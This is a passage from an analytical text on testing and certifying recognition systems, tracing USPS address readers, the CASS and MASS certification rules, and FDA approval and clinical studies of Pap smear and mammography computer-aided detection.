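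The results also show why a single measure was not enough. Out of 1,000 pieces of metered mail, the Burroughs machine would read 80 more than the Pitney Bowes machine and misread about four more. Ignoring differences in speed and in the mail tested, the Burroughs machine is better only if a misread letter does less than about twenty times as much harm as an unread one.

### One line or several

In October 1983 the Postal Service introduced ZIP+4, a nine-digit code that identified a city block, a building or a post office box. With all nine digits in the barcode, machines could sort a letter to the carrier's route. Single-line readers used only the last line of the address, so they could print the full barcode only if the sender had written all nine digits. Multi-line readers could also read the street address and look up the missing digits in a directory.

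The Postal Service planned to buy 403 more single-line readers. It expected ZIP+4 to reach 90% use among large business mailers within five years, although the five-digit code had taken twelve years to reach that level. By late May 1984, only 59 mailers had converted. Three members of Congress asked GAO and the Office of Technology Assessment whether the Service was buying the wrong machine.

For its *Comparative Review Of Single-Line And Multiline Optical Character Readers* (1984), GAO simulated both kinds of reader at different levels of ZIP+4 use. The first two columns give the share of mail that each reader could mark with a nine-digit barcode on the first pass. The others give the annual labor savings. For the multi-line figures, GAO assumed that the Postal Service would keep the 252 single-line readers it had already bought.

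| ZIP+4 use | Single-line barcodes | Multi-line barcodes | Work-years saved, single-line | Work-years saved, with multi-line |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 61% | 63% | 20,900 | 21,800 |
| 57% | 38% | 46% | 13,500 | 17,300 |
| 38% | 26% | 37% | 11,600 | 16,700 |

The choice hardly mattered if nearly every business adopted the new code, since the difference of 900 work-years in the top row is well within the sampling error of at least 2,300. The multi-line reader was much better if few businesses adopted the code.

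GAO estimated that a multi-line reader would cost about $45,000 extra, while the Postal Service estimated about $200,000. Neither could check its figure, because nobody had yet manufactured either of the models being compared. GAO also accepted that switching would delay the program by perhaps three to four years. In the cases it calculated, with ZIP+4 use between 57% and 90%, the delay would have lost between $508 million and $1.05 billion in savings. GAO left the decision open because the choice depended on how many mailers would use the code.

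The Office of Technology Assessment found a way to avoid most of the delay. The Service could buy the single-line machines and convert them all to multi-line reading as soon as possible. The Office estimated that this would be worth $40 million to $180 million more than the Service's plan if ZIP+4 use was medium or high, and $250 million to $820 million more if it was low. The advantage depended on whether someone could build a good conversion kit.

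The Postal Service signed the contract for single-line readers in July 1984. The following year it decided to switch to multi-line reading after all, because ZIP+4 use had fallen far short of the forecast, as GAO's *The Use of Multiline Optical Character Readers* (1986) explains. The reject option had limited the damage. When senders left out the extra digits, machines sorted less of the mail and people sorted more, but the mail still went out.

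### A handwriting reader that left most images unfinished

Multi-line readers still rejected about half of the letters they received, according to GAO's *Automation Is Taking Longer and Producing Less Than Expected* (1995). Some letters had addresses that didn't match the official directory, others were on paper that interfered with the camera, and the readers could not read handwriting.

The Service's answer was remote barcoding, which sends pictures of unread addresses to clerks elsewhere. The letter stays at the plant, where the machine prints an identification code on the back of the envelope and sets it aside. Once a clerk has typed enough of the address to determine the barcode, a sorter reads the identification code, matches the letter with the clerk's entry and prints the barcode on the front.

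In the 1990s the Service added the Remote Computer Reader, which tried to read the picture before a clerk saw it. It could spend longer on each address than the first reader, and it used methods designed for handwriting and poor print. It could also return a partial answer. If it read only the five-digit ZIP Code, for instance, the clerk didn't have to type that part.

Nine companies entered machines in tests in 1992 and 1993. Each machine processed 500,000 images of rejected mail, two thirds of them handwritten, and the testers scored a random sample of 20,000 in detail. The better machines read only about 14% of the addresses in full and another 46% in part. By USPS's calculation, this was enough to reduce the clerks' work by at least a quarter. Machines for the first 25 sites would cost $9.4 million, including spares and training units, and save $42.7 million a year by 1997. The purchase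 would have paid off well even if the machines had reduced the work by only 15%.

A machine that leaves six out of seven addresses unfinished would be useless on its own, but this one was well worth using because the clerks were already in place and it only had to recognize which addresses it could read.

The contracts limited errors to 2% in the first five digits and 4% in the remaining ones, and USPS reported that machines had met both limits in the tests. The Service held clerks to a similar standard, requiring them to type with 98% accuracy. The first 25 remote barcoding sites, which did not yet have the new readers, sent about 2% of letters the wrong way. These measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the Service clearly accepted some errors from both machines and clerks.

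A limit on the average error rate allows a much higher error rate on the hardest letters. In the table of 1,000 letters, a machine that accepts readings with at least 92% confidence has an error rate of 1.6% and would meet a 2% limit. But the last 100 letters it accepts have an error rate of 8%, and the easier letters bring the average down. A supplier whose payment depends on the read rate has an incentive to add such letters until the average reaches the limit, even though they would go to a clerk under Chow's rule.

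In 1995 the Service believed that no major breakthrough in character recognition was imminent, but later figures look very much like one. In 1996 the Remote Computer Reader recognized about 35% of printed letters and 2% of handwritten ones, according to Mailing Systems Technology. These rates fit the earlier tests, since a mixture of one third print and two thirds handwriting would give 13%. The same article, which is undated, puts modern systems at 93% of printed and about 88% of handwritten mail. Its author worked for Parascript, which sells recognition software, and he gives no error rates, although a supplier can raise any read rate by lowering the threshold. Still, lowering the threshold could not plausibly raise the handwriting rate from 2% to 88% without misreading much of the mail.

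### A million envelopes for a test

To measure such improvements, the Postal Service needed a *test deck*, a fixed set of items with known correct answers. *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*, by Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju, describes a plan for a very large one. Lawson worked for the Postal Service, and Setlur and Govindaraju worked at a document-recognition center it funded.

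The deck was to contain a million pictures of handwritten envelopes from at least 120 of the 251 sites that used the reader. Half would come from 20 selected sites, 25,000 from each, and half from 100 others. At least 250,000 printed envelopes would be scattered among them, because the system also had to tell print from handwriting.

The whole deck could be used to count how many envelopes a system reads, because that doesn't require the right answers. Measuring the error rate does require them, and they are expensive because people have to look up each address in the postal databases. The plan therefore called for answers to a random 100,000 of the handwritten envelopes. If a system read half of these and got 1% of those wrong, the margin of error would be less than a tenth of a percentage point, treating the envelopes as a simple random sample. This is more precise than the estimates lawyers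 get by checking 2,399 documents.

Lawson and colleagues wanted a very low limit on errors, partly because misread letters damage the Service's public reputation. A strict limit makes the accuracy of the reference answers more important. If a system and the reference answers are each wrong 1% of the time, up to half of the system's apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference answers.

Even an address doesn't always have one right answer. People leave out parts of it or write digits that could be a 1 or a 7. ZIP Codes change, and post office boxes get new owners, so an answer that was right when someone checked it may be wrong against a newer database. The plan dealt with this in several ways:

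- Written rules would settle which barcode an incomplete or ambiguous address should receive.
- The people preparing the answers and the system on test would use databases from the same date.
- Two people could code the same envelope independently, with a third to resolve any difference.
- Suppliers could review the official answers and dispute them.

To save time, the center sometimes ran its own handwriting software first and had people correct the result. Unlike the expert under the *Broiler Chicken* protocol, who coded blind, these people could see the software's answers. Because the deck was meant to evaluate handwriting software, this could make a system similar to the center's look better than it was.

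### What happened to the clerks

The Service had hoped to hire contractors for the typing and to phase the work out as the machines improved. Two postal unions challenged the plan, and after an arbitrator's decision the Service agreed in 1993 to use its own employees. By 1995 it expected remote barcoding to last much longer than first planned and to handle 28% of letters instead of 17%.

The Service once had about 32,000 of these clerks at 55 remote encoding centers, according to The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union. By July 2022, only the Salt Lake City center remained, with about 870 clerks. The magazine credits better handwriting recognition for the decline, though people were also sending fewer letters. The remaining center still received an average of three million pictures a day, down from 4.7 million the year before, and was hiring.

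As the machines took over the easier mail, the keyers handled the rest. One envelope was addressed to "The yellow house across from the gas station and next to the drugstore." The keyer could not complete the address but used its ZIP Code to send the letter to the local post office, in case somebody there knew the house. Keyers have a reject option too, and can pass a letter to someone who may know more than they do.

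### Cheap mistakes and confident ones

The Service could tolerate machine errors because most of them cost little and were easy to see and correct. A letter delivered to the wrong address is usually intact, and the carrier or the person who receives it can put it back in the mail. A responsive email left in the discard set reaches no one who could correct the mistake. Even for mail, an average cost of 60 cents per error would be far too low for letters that contain a payment or a legal notice with a deadline, and the machine cannot identify those letters.

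Even a small error rate produces many errors at high volume. The first 25 sites handled 5.6 billion pictures a year. If the new readers completed 14% of them and misread the ZIP Code on the maximum allowed 2% of those, they would misdirect about 16 million letters a year.

Managers had accepted the machines' error rate, but the savings also depended on the trust of the carriers, who could see the mistakes. By the end of fiscal 1994, about 50,000 city routes received letters that machines had already put in delivery order. GAO found that carriers on a third of these routes still sorted the letters by hand. Postal inspectors who visited some of the first offices to use the system cited carriers' distrust of its accuracy as one of the main reasons it saved so little time.

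The reject option fails when the machine is confident and wrong. If the sender neatly writes the ZIP Code of another town, a single-line reader will read every digit correctly and send the letter to the wrong place. An outdated database can have the same effect. If 20 of the 500 letters that the machine reads most confidently in our example have such a fault, no threshold in the table will catch them. They add $12 to every row, doubling the lowest cost.

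Chow's rule assumes that the stated confidence is accurate, and one can't tell from the rejected items whether it is. USPS noted in 1992 that errors by the new reader were less critical when clerks worked alongside it, because clerks could "catch" and correct most of them. But clerks never see an envelope whose address the machine has completed, so they can't catch errors there. The Service then expected the reader to complete 6% of addresses and to find only the five-digit code on another 44%, so clerks would still have seen most of its answers. As the readers improved and completed more addresses, clerks could check a smaller share of their answers.

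Finding the errors that a machine makes with high confidence requires checking a random sample of the items it accepted, as lawyers do with the discard set. This also applies to a language model that reports a confidence level for a document. The Postal Service could also learn about errors from returned letters, but a party to a lawsuit that samples only the documents its software marked as doubtful will learn nothing about the ones the software discarded with high confidence.

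## Certifying a product on a standard test

Many American address-reading machines belong to businesses that send mail in bulk. These businesses print their own barcodes, and USPS charges them less postage because it no longer has to do that work. USPS wants the barcodes to be right, so it tests the products these businesses use.

In *certification*, a product passes a standard test, and its users may then run it on their own material until the certificate expires. *Validation* checks one particular use, on material from that use. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol is validation, because its recall estimate describes one party's review of one collection. If the party used the same software in its next lawsuit, it would have to draw new samples. Certification is cheaper because many users share one test, but their material may be harder than the test material.

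USPS states in *CASS*, its page about its certification program for software, that the program does not measure the accuracy of the codes in a mailer's own address file. Software can confirm a much smaller share of a real list than it must get right on the test. Data Axle (2024), which sells consumer mailing lists, reported on a USPS form that its software had confirmed 377 million of the 439 million addresses on one list, or 86%. The software needed at least 98.5% to pass the main parts of the test. The lower figure doesn't mean the software made mistakes, since many of the addresses may have been incomplete or wrong.

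Certification suits addresses better than legal documents, because an address has the same correct code no matter who is writing to it, while an email can be responsive in one lawsuit and irrelevant in the next. USPS also assigns the codes, so it can check answers against its own database.

The US Postal Service runs two certification programs. The Coding Accuracy Support System (CASS) tests address-matching software, which looks up the addresses on a mailing list and adds the postal codes. The Multiline Accuracy Support System (MASS) tests the machines mailers use to read addresses and the stations where their employees type them in.

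### The practice file and the graded file

A developer goes through CASS as follows:

1. It can download a practice file of about 150,000 addresses with the correct answers. USPS does not look at the results.
2. It orders a second file of about the same size and mixture, without answers, and runs its software on it.
3. USPS grades the answers. If the software misses the mark for any one kind of code, it fails the whole test, and the developer receives a report of the addresses it got wrong.
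4. If the software passes, USPS issues a certificate that covers everyone who uses the product unmodified.

Some of the test addresses contain deliberate faults, such as a misspelled street or a missing ZIP Code. Everyone must use the same frozen copy of the postal databases.

These are the current pass marks:

| What the software must get right | Pass mark |
|---|---:|
| Five-digit ZIP Code | 98.5% |
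| Nine-digit code (ZIP+4) | 98.5% |
| Carrier route | 98.5% |
| New address, where a place has changed its addresses for the 911 emergency system | 98.5% |
| Delivery point, two digits that usually come from the house or box number | 100% |
| Whether USPS delivers to that exact address | 100% |
| Position along the carrier's route (optional) | 100% |
| Whether the address is a home or a business (optional) | 100% |
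| All codes for "perfect" addresses | 100% |

A passing score of 98.5% on 150,000 addresses allows up to 2,250 errors. Under USPS's *CASS Technical Guide* (2018), an address with even one wrong field counts as wrong.

USPS has explained only one of the 100% marks, the one for perfect addresses. The *MASS Technical Guide* (2011) describes a perfect address as complete, correctly written, and impossible to confuse with any other entry in the database, so software should never get it wrong. The other 100% marks probably exist because those answers require no judgment once the software has found the right address. For example, the delivery point for 1234 Main Street is 34, and for 8 Main Street it is 08. The software can also look up whether USPS delivers to a house. USPS allows some errors in the harder task of deciding which street a misspelled name refers to.

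The test also has a reject option. Software must code some addresses, may leave others blank, and must not code a third group because they are ambiguous. "104 Main St" is ambiguous if the town has both a North and a South Main Street and the databases don't show which one the sender meant. Leaving an optional address blank doesn't affect the score, but coding it wrongly counts as an error. With a pass mark of 98.5%, it takes about 66 right answers to offset one wrong one, so a product close to the mark should attempt an optional address only if it has a better than 98.5% chance of being right. This is the same as Chow's rule, except that the pass mark sets the threshold instead of a cost in cents.

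### A box of envelopes for every machine

CASS tests software only on typed text. A machine that reads mail must also photograph the envelope, recognize the characters and print a legible barcode. MASS tests all of this in stages. First the software passes CASS, then the manufacturer passes MASS on a representative machine, and finally each mailer tests its own machines.

According to USPS's *MASS Technical Guide* (2018), USPS sends the mailer 2,000 envelopes for a reader or 350 for a typing station, and the pass mark is again 98.5%. The machine must be set up as it would be for ordinary mail. The owner's employees, not the manufacturer's, are supposed to run the test, which avoids one of the faults GAO found in 1983 in the Postal Service's own tests. A mailer that moves a machine, even within the same building, must retest it within 45 days and can keep claiming discounts in the meantime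 if it tells USPS promptly.

MASS is closer to validation than CASS because it tests every machine. The test can catch a dirty lens or a badly adjusted printer in one mailer's plant, but it uses only envelopes that USPS supplies.

USPS once supervised these tests more closely. Its *MASS Technical Guide* (1999) required a postal employee to be present when the mailer opened the box. The deck for a reader then had about 3,500 envelopes, and the pass mark was 96%. USPS counted two errors if a manufacturer's machine gave a worse answer from an envelope than its software had given from typed text, or if a mailer's machine did worse than the manufacturer's. The extra error penalized faults in the reader rather than the difficulty of the address.

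By 2011 USPS no longer required a witness, had raised the pass mark to 98.5%, and had become more tolerant of machines that rejected envelopes. The 2011 guide paired a 1.5% penalty for misreadings with a 7.5% allowance for rejected envelopes, because USPS wanted machines to reject ambiguous addresses instead of printing barcodes that might be wrong.

These results depend partly on luck. In a deck of 2,000, a passing score of 98.5% allows 30 errors. If we treat the envelopes as a random sample and every error as equal, a reader with a 2% error rate has about a 6% chance of passing. A typing station with the same error rate has a 30% chance, because it can make five errors in 350 and still pass. After a failure, USPS sends a new deck, and the reader's chance of passing at least once in five attempts is about 27%. MASS fees depend on the number of decks or tests, which discourages endless attempts,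 but CASS fees depend on how many configurations USPS certifies, so a developer pays nothing extra to try again.

### Cheaper postage and the checks that come with it

Buying certified software is optional, but USPS's addressing rules, *602 Addressing*, require mailers to prepare their addresses with certified methods to get the lower "automation" prices. *Direct Testimony of Joe Lubenow* (Lubenow, 2000), submitted to the Postal Rate Commission, gives the prices then in force for advertising letters. The basic price was 23.5 cents, and a barcoded letter in the five-digit category cost 16 cents. On a million letters the difference was $75,000, though part of that discount was for sorting the mail.

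The discount also gives developers a strong reason to stay certified, because their customers lose it if they don't. Certified software prints a summary form that mailers submit with their mail, but it must not print the form when run in an uncertified configuration. USPS can take back discounts mailers have already received if a developer fails to report an emergency change to its product.

But the discount also encourages mailers to get a code for every address they can. Lubenow, whose employer sold address services to mailers, put typical match rates at around 95%. The remaining letters generally went at the regular price. Two certified packages could differ by as much as 1% in the addresses they coded, so some companies ran several and used a code if any package returned one. On a list of a million addresses, doing this might earn the discount for another 10,000 letters.

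Lubenow considered this harmless because the extra codes generally held up when checked. He may have been right about most of them, but the practice weakens the reject option. One package may correctly leave an address blank, and the mailer then uses the code from a less strict package. Each package passed the test alone, which is weak evidence of the combination's error rate. By 2018 USPS required anyone who integrated certified software with another product to certify the result separately.

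A certificate does not guarantee that USPS will accept the mail at the lower price. The postal rules state this for a related program that certifies sorting software. Clerks check a sample of the mail when it arrives, and the mailer pays more if the sample fails. MERLIN, one of the machines used for these checks, verifies the nine-digit codes. It has zero tolerance for two dummy endings, 0000 and an invalid 9999, and software that returns either ending during certification fails automatically.

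USPS goes further with outdated addresses, counting errors across a whole month's mail. Mailers who claim certain bulk prices must compare their lists with customers' change-of-address orders within 95 days before mailing. Sorting machines then record how many pieces still carry an old address. If the share exceeds 0.5% for the month, the mailer pays an extra charge on every piece above that limit. A company that sent a million letters, 8,000 of them to old addresses, would pay the charge on 3,000.

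USPS could not reliably enforce such a low limit by sampling. If clerks checked 1,000 of those letters and found eight with old addresses, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.35% to 1.6%, and the mailer could reasonably argue that it had met the limit. USPS can check every letter because its machines handle them all anyway. The parties to a lawsuit cannot check every document in a discard set as cheaply.

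These checks find problems that no product test could. For example, certified software may supply the correct code for a house even though the occupant moved away last year.

### Tuning a product to the test

Developers have plenty of help in preparing for CASS. The practice file has the same mixture of addresses as the graded one, and a failed attempt produces a list of mistakes to fix. Much of this help is useful, since a program that can handle 150,000 varied addresses can do a good part of its job. USPS presents the test as a way to diagnose faulty software. The danger is that a developer will add fixes that work only on the test, or submit a version that checks addresses more carefully than the one it sells.

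USPS's *Terms and Conditions for CASS Certification for Software Developers* (2022) contains several rules against this:

- The developer must run the test in the same configuration that processes customers' addresses.
- It may not add an override switch or any other processing method that could alter the intended output.
- The software must write every answer itself, without manual help.
- The developer may not advertise its score.
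- USPS may test the certified product at random. If the product falls short, the developer has 45 days to correct it and pass again, or it loses the certificate.

The ban on advertising removes one reason to raise a test score by a few tenths of a percentage point. It also leaves buyers unable to tell a product that barely passed from one that made almost no mistakes.

The frozen databases make cheating easier because they carry an impossible date, such as 99/99/2013. A dishonest developer could write software that recognizes the date and behaves differently during a test. The terms forbid this, but the developer runs the test on its own premises, so the random checks are important.

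Mailers can prepare their machines too. In 2011 USPS advised them to clean the reader, pay particular attention to the optics and run the manufacturer's diagnostic routine before starting. This is sensible maintenance, but a machine prepared this way may do better than it would at the end of a busy week. USPS's *Terms and Conditions for MASS Certification for End-Users* (2022) therefore allows USPS to test a mailer's machine without warning. If the machine fails, the mailer has the same 45 days to fix the problem before it loses its discounts.

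### When the test or the product changes

A certificate applies to a particular version of a product. Developers must report every change, and USPS decides within five business days whether the new version needs another test. If USPS does not reply, the developer can assume approval. A developer with an urgent fix can release it first and report it within two days. The FDA also has to deal with updates to medical software, and it can approve some planned changes in advance.

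Even an unchanged product must pass the test again, because CASS certificates expire at the end of each two-year period. The current period ends on July 31, 2028. USPS's *MASS*, the page about the scheme for machines, still describes a yearly requirement, although the two schemes' shared list of certified products gives the 2028 date. The databases also expire. Under USPS's *Archived DMM* (2004), an old edition of the mailing rules, mailers could use the database released on February 15 only until May 31. Certified software must block access to outdated data.

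Retesting does little good if the test is out of date. USPS revises its matching rules in lettered cycles, and the current one is Cycle O. The previous one, Cycle N, lasted from 2011 to August 2023, according to Experian Data Quality's *CASS Cycle O FAQ*. USPS's *CASS Cycle O* (2021) lists the planned additions, which were meant to reduce undeliverable mail. They include street addresses that really belong to a post office box, and areas where USPS delivers only to boxes. Twelve years is a long time to wait for such changes, but frequent changes would force every developer to keep rewriting its software.

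Sometimes the fault lies in what the test counts as correct. In 2000, basic certified software matched addresses to ranges of house numbers. If the odd numbers from 101 to 199 on North Main Street shared a code, the software would return that code for number 179 even if no such house existed. The letter could then earn a discount even though nobody could deliver it. A higher test score would not have fixed this, because the test counted the code as correct. USPS later required the software to check each address against its list of actual delivery points. If the house number is not on the list, the software may return only the five-digit ZIP Code.

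### Unusual mail

A high average score can hide poor results on rare kinds of address. In 1999 USPS therefore required software to score 96% in each compulsory category, so that good results on ordinary addresses could not make up for failures on, say, addresses with a missing direction. This works only for difficulties that someone has thought to make into a category.

The MASS envelopes vary much less than real mail. Each is a white window envelope holding a white sheet with the address printed on it. They suit a test of whether the machine can look up difficult addresses, but they are little use for testing how it handles colored paper, glossy covers or faint ink. For typing stations that work from pictures of envelopes, USPS printed half of the 2011 deck in a script font that automatic readers were meant to reject, so that people had something to type. But a single machine-printed font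 is no substitute for the handwriting of thousands of people.

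## Approval as an aid to a human reader, and what use then showed

USPS certifies a product by scoring the product's own answers. The same test would not be enough to judge software that marks mammograms, because the radiologist still decides what to do about each mark. When the FDA approves such software as an *aid*, the approval covers only its use by a radiologist in this way. A company would need separate permission to sell the same program to read mammograms without a radiologist.

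Makers found it easier to win approval for software as an aid to a human reader, because the reader could catch its mistakes before they affected the patient. But the outcome then depends on what the reader does with the software's marks, and the early approval studies measured very little of that.

### Choosing which Pap smears to recheck

A similar arrangement already existed for Pap smears, which are samples of cells from the cervix. A laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist searches each slide under a microscope for a few abnormal cells among many thousands of normal ones, and sometimes misses them. US rules under a 1988 law therefore require laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the slides they have read as negative, including some chosen at random and some from women at high risk.

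If 100 of 10,000 slides read as negative are actually abnormal, a random recheck of 1,000 will include only about 10 of them. In 1995 the FDA approved AutoPap, a machine that scored negative slides so that the laboratory could recheck the most suspicious ones instead. If half of the 100 abnormal slides were among the 1,000 with the highest scores, the laboratory could catch up to 50 of them with the same amount of work. Even a mediocre machine would do better than random selection. It also could not affect the original reading, because a person had already looked at every slide.

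The FDA approved PAPNET the same year, also for rechecking negative slides. PAPNET picked out 128 pictures of cells from each slide and showed them to a cytotechnologist, who decided whether to go back to the microscope. It gave laboratories an extra set of pictures to review for every slide they put through it, whereas AutoPap redirected work that the rules already required. PAPNET's maker filed for bankruptcy in 1999.

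In 1998 the FDA approved AutoPap for a larger role, primary screening, in which the machine examined the slides first. A laboratory could then report the lowest-scoring slides, up to a quarter of the total, as negative without anyone looking at them. Nobody would catch the machine's mistakes on those slides, so it was no longer just an aid to a human reader. Its maker had to compare the combined work of machine and staff with ordinary laboratory practice, a harder test than beating a random recheck.

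### An aid that could only add findings

The case for mammogram software was much like the case for AutoPap's first use. Suppose a radiologist working alone would find 80 of 100 cancers. The radiologist reads the films, decides which women to call back, and only then looks at the software's marks. The radiologist may use the marks to add women to the list but not to remove any. However bad the software is, the radiologist still finds the 80, plus any others that the marks help find.

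If everyone follows these steps, a cancer that the software misses causes no additional harm. The harms it could cause are needless tests and wasted time. A maker therefore has to show that the software marks some cancers that radiologists overlook, and that radiologists who use it do not call back many more women. The maker does not have to show that the software reads mammograms as well as a person does.

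The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for a program called Second Look lists no known direct risks and concludes that the software does not increase the potential for missed lesions "when Second Look™ is used as labeled."

The safety argument therefore depended on the instructions. ImageChecker was the first such product, and its approval statement in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database describes marks that come to the radiologist's attention after the initial reading. Hologic's *ImageChecker D v8.1–8.3 User Manual*, for a later version, tells radiologists to switch on the marks only after the first reading and warns them not to drop a suspicious finding because the software failed to mark it.

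Other breast-imaging products had more difficulty getting approval. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Mammography and Beyond* (2001) describes the T-Scan 2000, which measured the electrical properties of breast tissue. Its maker also presented it as an aid, and reported that it improved both the sensitivity and the specificity of mammography. But the FDA's advisers feared that some women with cancer would forgo a biopsy because of its results, and the FDA refused approval until the company had done more studies. The T-Scan could lead a doctor to dismiss a correct suspicion of cancer, a risk that ImageChecker did not pose when used as instructed.

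The FDA was also strict about digital mammography, which replaced the film itself and so affected every reading. It wanted evidence that radiologists would miss no more cancers than they did with film. The FDA approved the first digital system in January 2000, more than four years after its advisers started discussing how to test one.

### The evidence for ImageChecker

ImageChecker scanned mammogram films with a laser and displayed its marks on monitors. The FDA (1998) announced that the device had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 out of 100 cancers to almost 88. The agency based its approval on studies of more than 40,000 mammograms by the manufacturer, R2 Technology.

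The FDA estimated that radiologists overlooked about half of the 20 cancers they missed, and saw the other half but thought them benign. Software that points to a location can help mainly with the overlooked cancers, so finding eight more cancers would mean catching most of those ten.

The gain seems to have been calculated rather than counted. R2's three studies, as the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council describe them, found that the software did not increase the share of women sent for further tests, marked a high percentage of cancers, and gave consistent results. None of these findings is a count of the extra cancers radiologists found by using it.

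To estimate the benefit, makers turned to old films. When a radiologist finds a cancer, it is often possible to go back to the woman's previous mammogram and see an early sign that somebody missed. If the software marks that place on the old film, it might have led to an earlier diagnosis. The 2002 summary for Second Look shows how its maker turned this idea into a number:

1. Seventeen institutions supplied earlier mammograms from women who had since received a diagnosis of breast cancer. Radiologists had originally read these films as normal or benign. The company could use 377 cases.
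2. Three radiologists reread the films without knowing the outcome. At least one of them recommended further tests in 313 cases.
3. Two more radiologists, who could see the later films, checked the locations. In 177 of the 313 cases, at least one recommendation pointed to the place where the cancer later turned up.
4. The software marked the right place in 62.7% of the 177, or 111 cases.
5. A radiologist might dismiss even a correct mark. The company therefore counted each of these cases as a third, two thirds or one whole, according to how many of the three radiologists had picked out the cancer unaided. This reduced the total to 80.3.
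6. It divided 80.3 by 306, its highest estimate of the number of cancers visible on the old films. The result was a 26.2% reduction in missed cancers.

The FDA treated 26.2% as a minimum, but no radiologist had used the software in this part of the study. The calculation assumes that a radiologist in a clinic would act on a correct mark at least as often as the three radiologists had spotted the same cancer unaided. But those three were unusually quick to suspect cancer. In 136 of the 377 cases, they recommended tests only for places where no cancer was later confirmed. A radiologist who did that in a clinic would send many healthy women for tests.

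A separate study measured how many more women radiologists sent for further tests when they used the software. Ten radiologists read 3,946 new screening mammograms and recommended further tests for 657 women. After looking at the software's marks, they added 20 women, a very small increase. The summary does not report how many of the 20 had cancer. If five women in 1,000 had cancer and radiologists missed a fifth of them, the whole group would have contained only about four missed cancers, too few to measure a benefit. The company had estimated the benefit from one set of women and the increase in further tests from another.

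The FDA did not send Second Look to its outside advisers, because the evidence largely duplicated what they had already reviewed. Those advisers had unanimously endorsed ImageChecker in 1998, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. The FDA required R2 to run another study after approval to measure more accurately how ImageChecker affected correct and false findings.

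Edward Sickles, head of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, called R2's ImageChecker workstation "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist" in Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998). Its list price was $179,500. The article reports that R2 welcomed the demands of premarket approval because they might keep out competitors with less money.

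R2 later reduced one of its claims. According to beudamed's *P970058 S012*, a copy of an FDA record, the company had said that for every 100,000 cancers found by screening, ImageChecker could lead to early detection of an additional 30,500. In February 2002 the FDA approved a new claim, that the software could lead to earlier detection of up to 23.4% of the cancers that screening already found, in women who had had a mammogram 9 to 24 months before. The new wording made it clearer that screening would have found these cancers anyway, but later.

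### Medicare starts to pay

In 2001 radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in the United States. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD for 74% of the screening mammograms of Medicare patients. By 2015 Medicare paid roughly $7 per exam for CAD and many private insurers paid more than $20, for a national total of over $400 million a year.

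Besides money, Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, who became the best-known critic of CAD, also cited radiologists' legitimate fear of missing a cancer as a reason, in AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*. A radiologist who overlooks a cancer may have to explain it to the patient or a court, but is unlikely to be sued over a mark they looked at and dismissed.

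### Results from ordinary clinics

Researchers could now compare mammograms read with and without CAD in ordinary practice. The main American studies used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammogram records to cancer registries. The registries show which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening, including women whose mammograms a radiologist had called normal.

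Fenton and colleagues published the first large study in 2007, covering 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics started using ImageChecker during that time. Their radiologists then called back 13.2% of women, up from 10.1%, or about 31 more in every 1,000, and the biopsy rate rose by nearly 20%. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, at about 4.2 per 1,000 women.

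Overall accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, was also lower with CAD, at 0.871 compared with 0.919 without it. This measure is the chance that a radiologist will rate a random mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without. In an editorial quoted by MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*, the radiologist Ferris Hall called the study the most comprehensive analysis of CAD in breast screening so far and found its results surprising and disappointing.

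The evidence of extra callbacks was strong, but the evidence on missed cancers was limited because only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the 84.0% figure ran from 77.3% to 89.4%, so the study could not rule out the eight-point gain the FDA had announced in 1998.

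A larger study by Fenton's group in 2011 covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 clinics, 25 of which used CAD. According to NEJM Clinician, 1,013 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. Sensitivity did not change at the clinics that adopted CAD. Callbacks rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, a much smaller increase than in the first study.

Both earlier studies used film mammograms. In 2015 the radiologist Constance Lehman and colleagues published a study of 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists, who used CAD for about four fifths of the mammograms. The software had improved by then, and many radiologists were used to it. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* reported that the radiologists still did no better with CAD than without it.

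| | Fenton, 2007 | Fenton, 2011 | Lehman, 2015 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancers among women screened with CAD | 156 | 1,013 | 2,520 |
| Sensitivity without CAD | 80.4% | no change | 87.3% |
| Sensitivity with CAD | 84.0% | no change | 85.3% |
| Women called back without CAD | 10.1% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Women called back with CAD | 13.2% | 8.9% | 8.7% |

Lehman's study was large enough to rule out a big benefit. After adjusting for differences such as the women's ages, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding a cancer with CAD were between 0.60 and 1.10 times the odds without it. Even at the top of that range, CAD would raise sensitivity only from 87.3% to about 88.3%.

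Lehman's group also looked at 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD. These radiologists detected 89.6% of cancers without CAD and 83.3% with it. This suggests that the software made them worse, but the researchers advised caution. The radiologists had read only about an eighth of their mammograms without CAD, and they may have used it for the more difficult ones. The women were also not randomly assigned to either method.

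The British CADET II trial did use random assignment, but it tested whether one person using computer-aided detection could do as well as the two people who normally read each mammogram in Britain. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the results for 31,057 women at three English centers, about 29,000 of whom had their mammograms read both ways.

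Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with computer-aided detection found 198. The single reader called back slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%. The 227 appear to be all the cancers that at least one method found. If so, both methods found only 170 of them, and each found nearly 30 that the other missed.

This trial produced the best result CAD ever had, and it suggests that CAD could save radiologists a good deal of time in countries with double reading. It does not contradict the American studies. Most American clinics already had only one reader, and the trial had no group in which one person read without CAD, so it could not measure how much the software helped.

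### Thousands of false marks and a few useful ones

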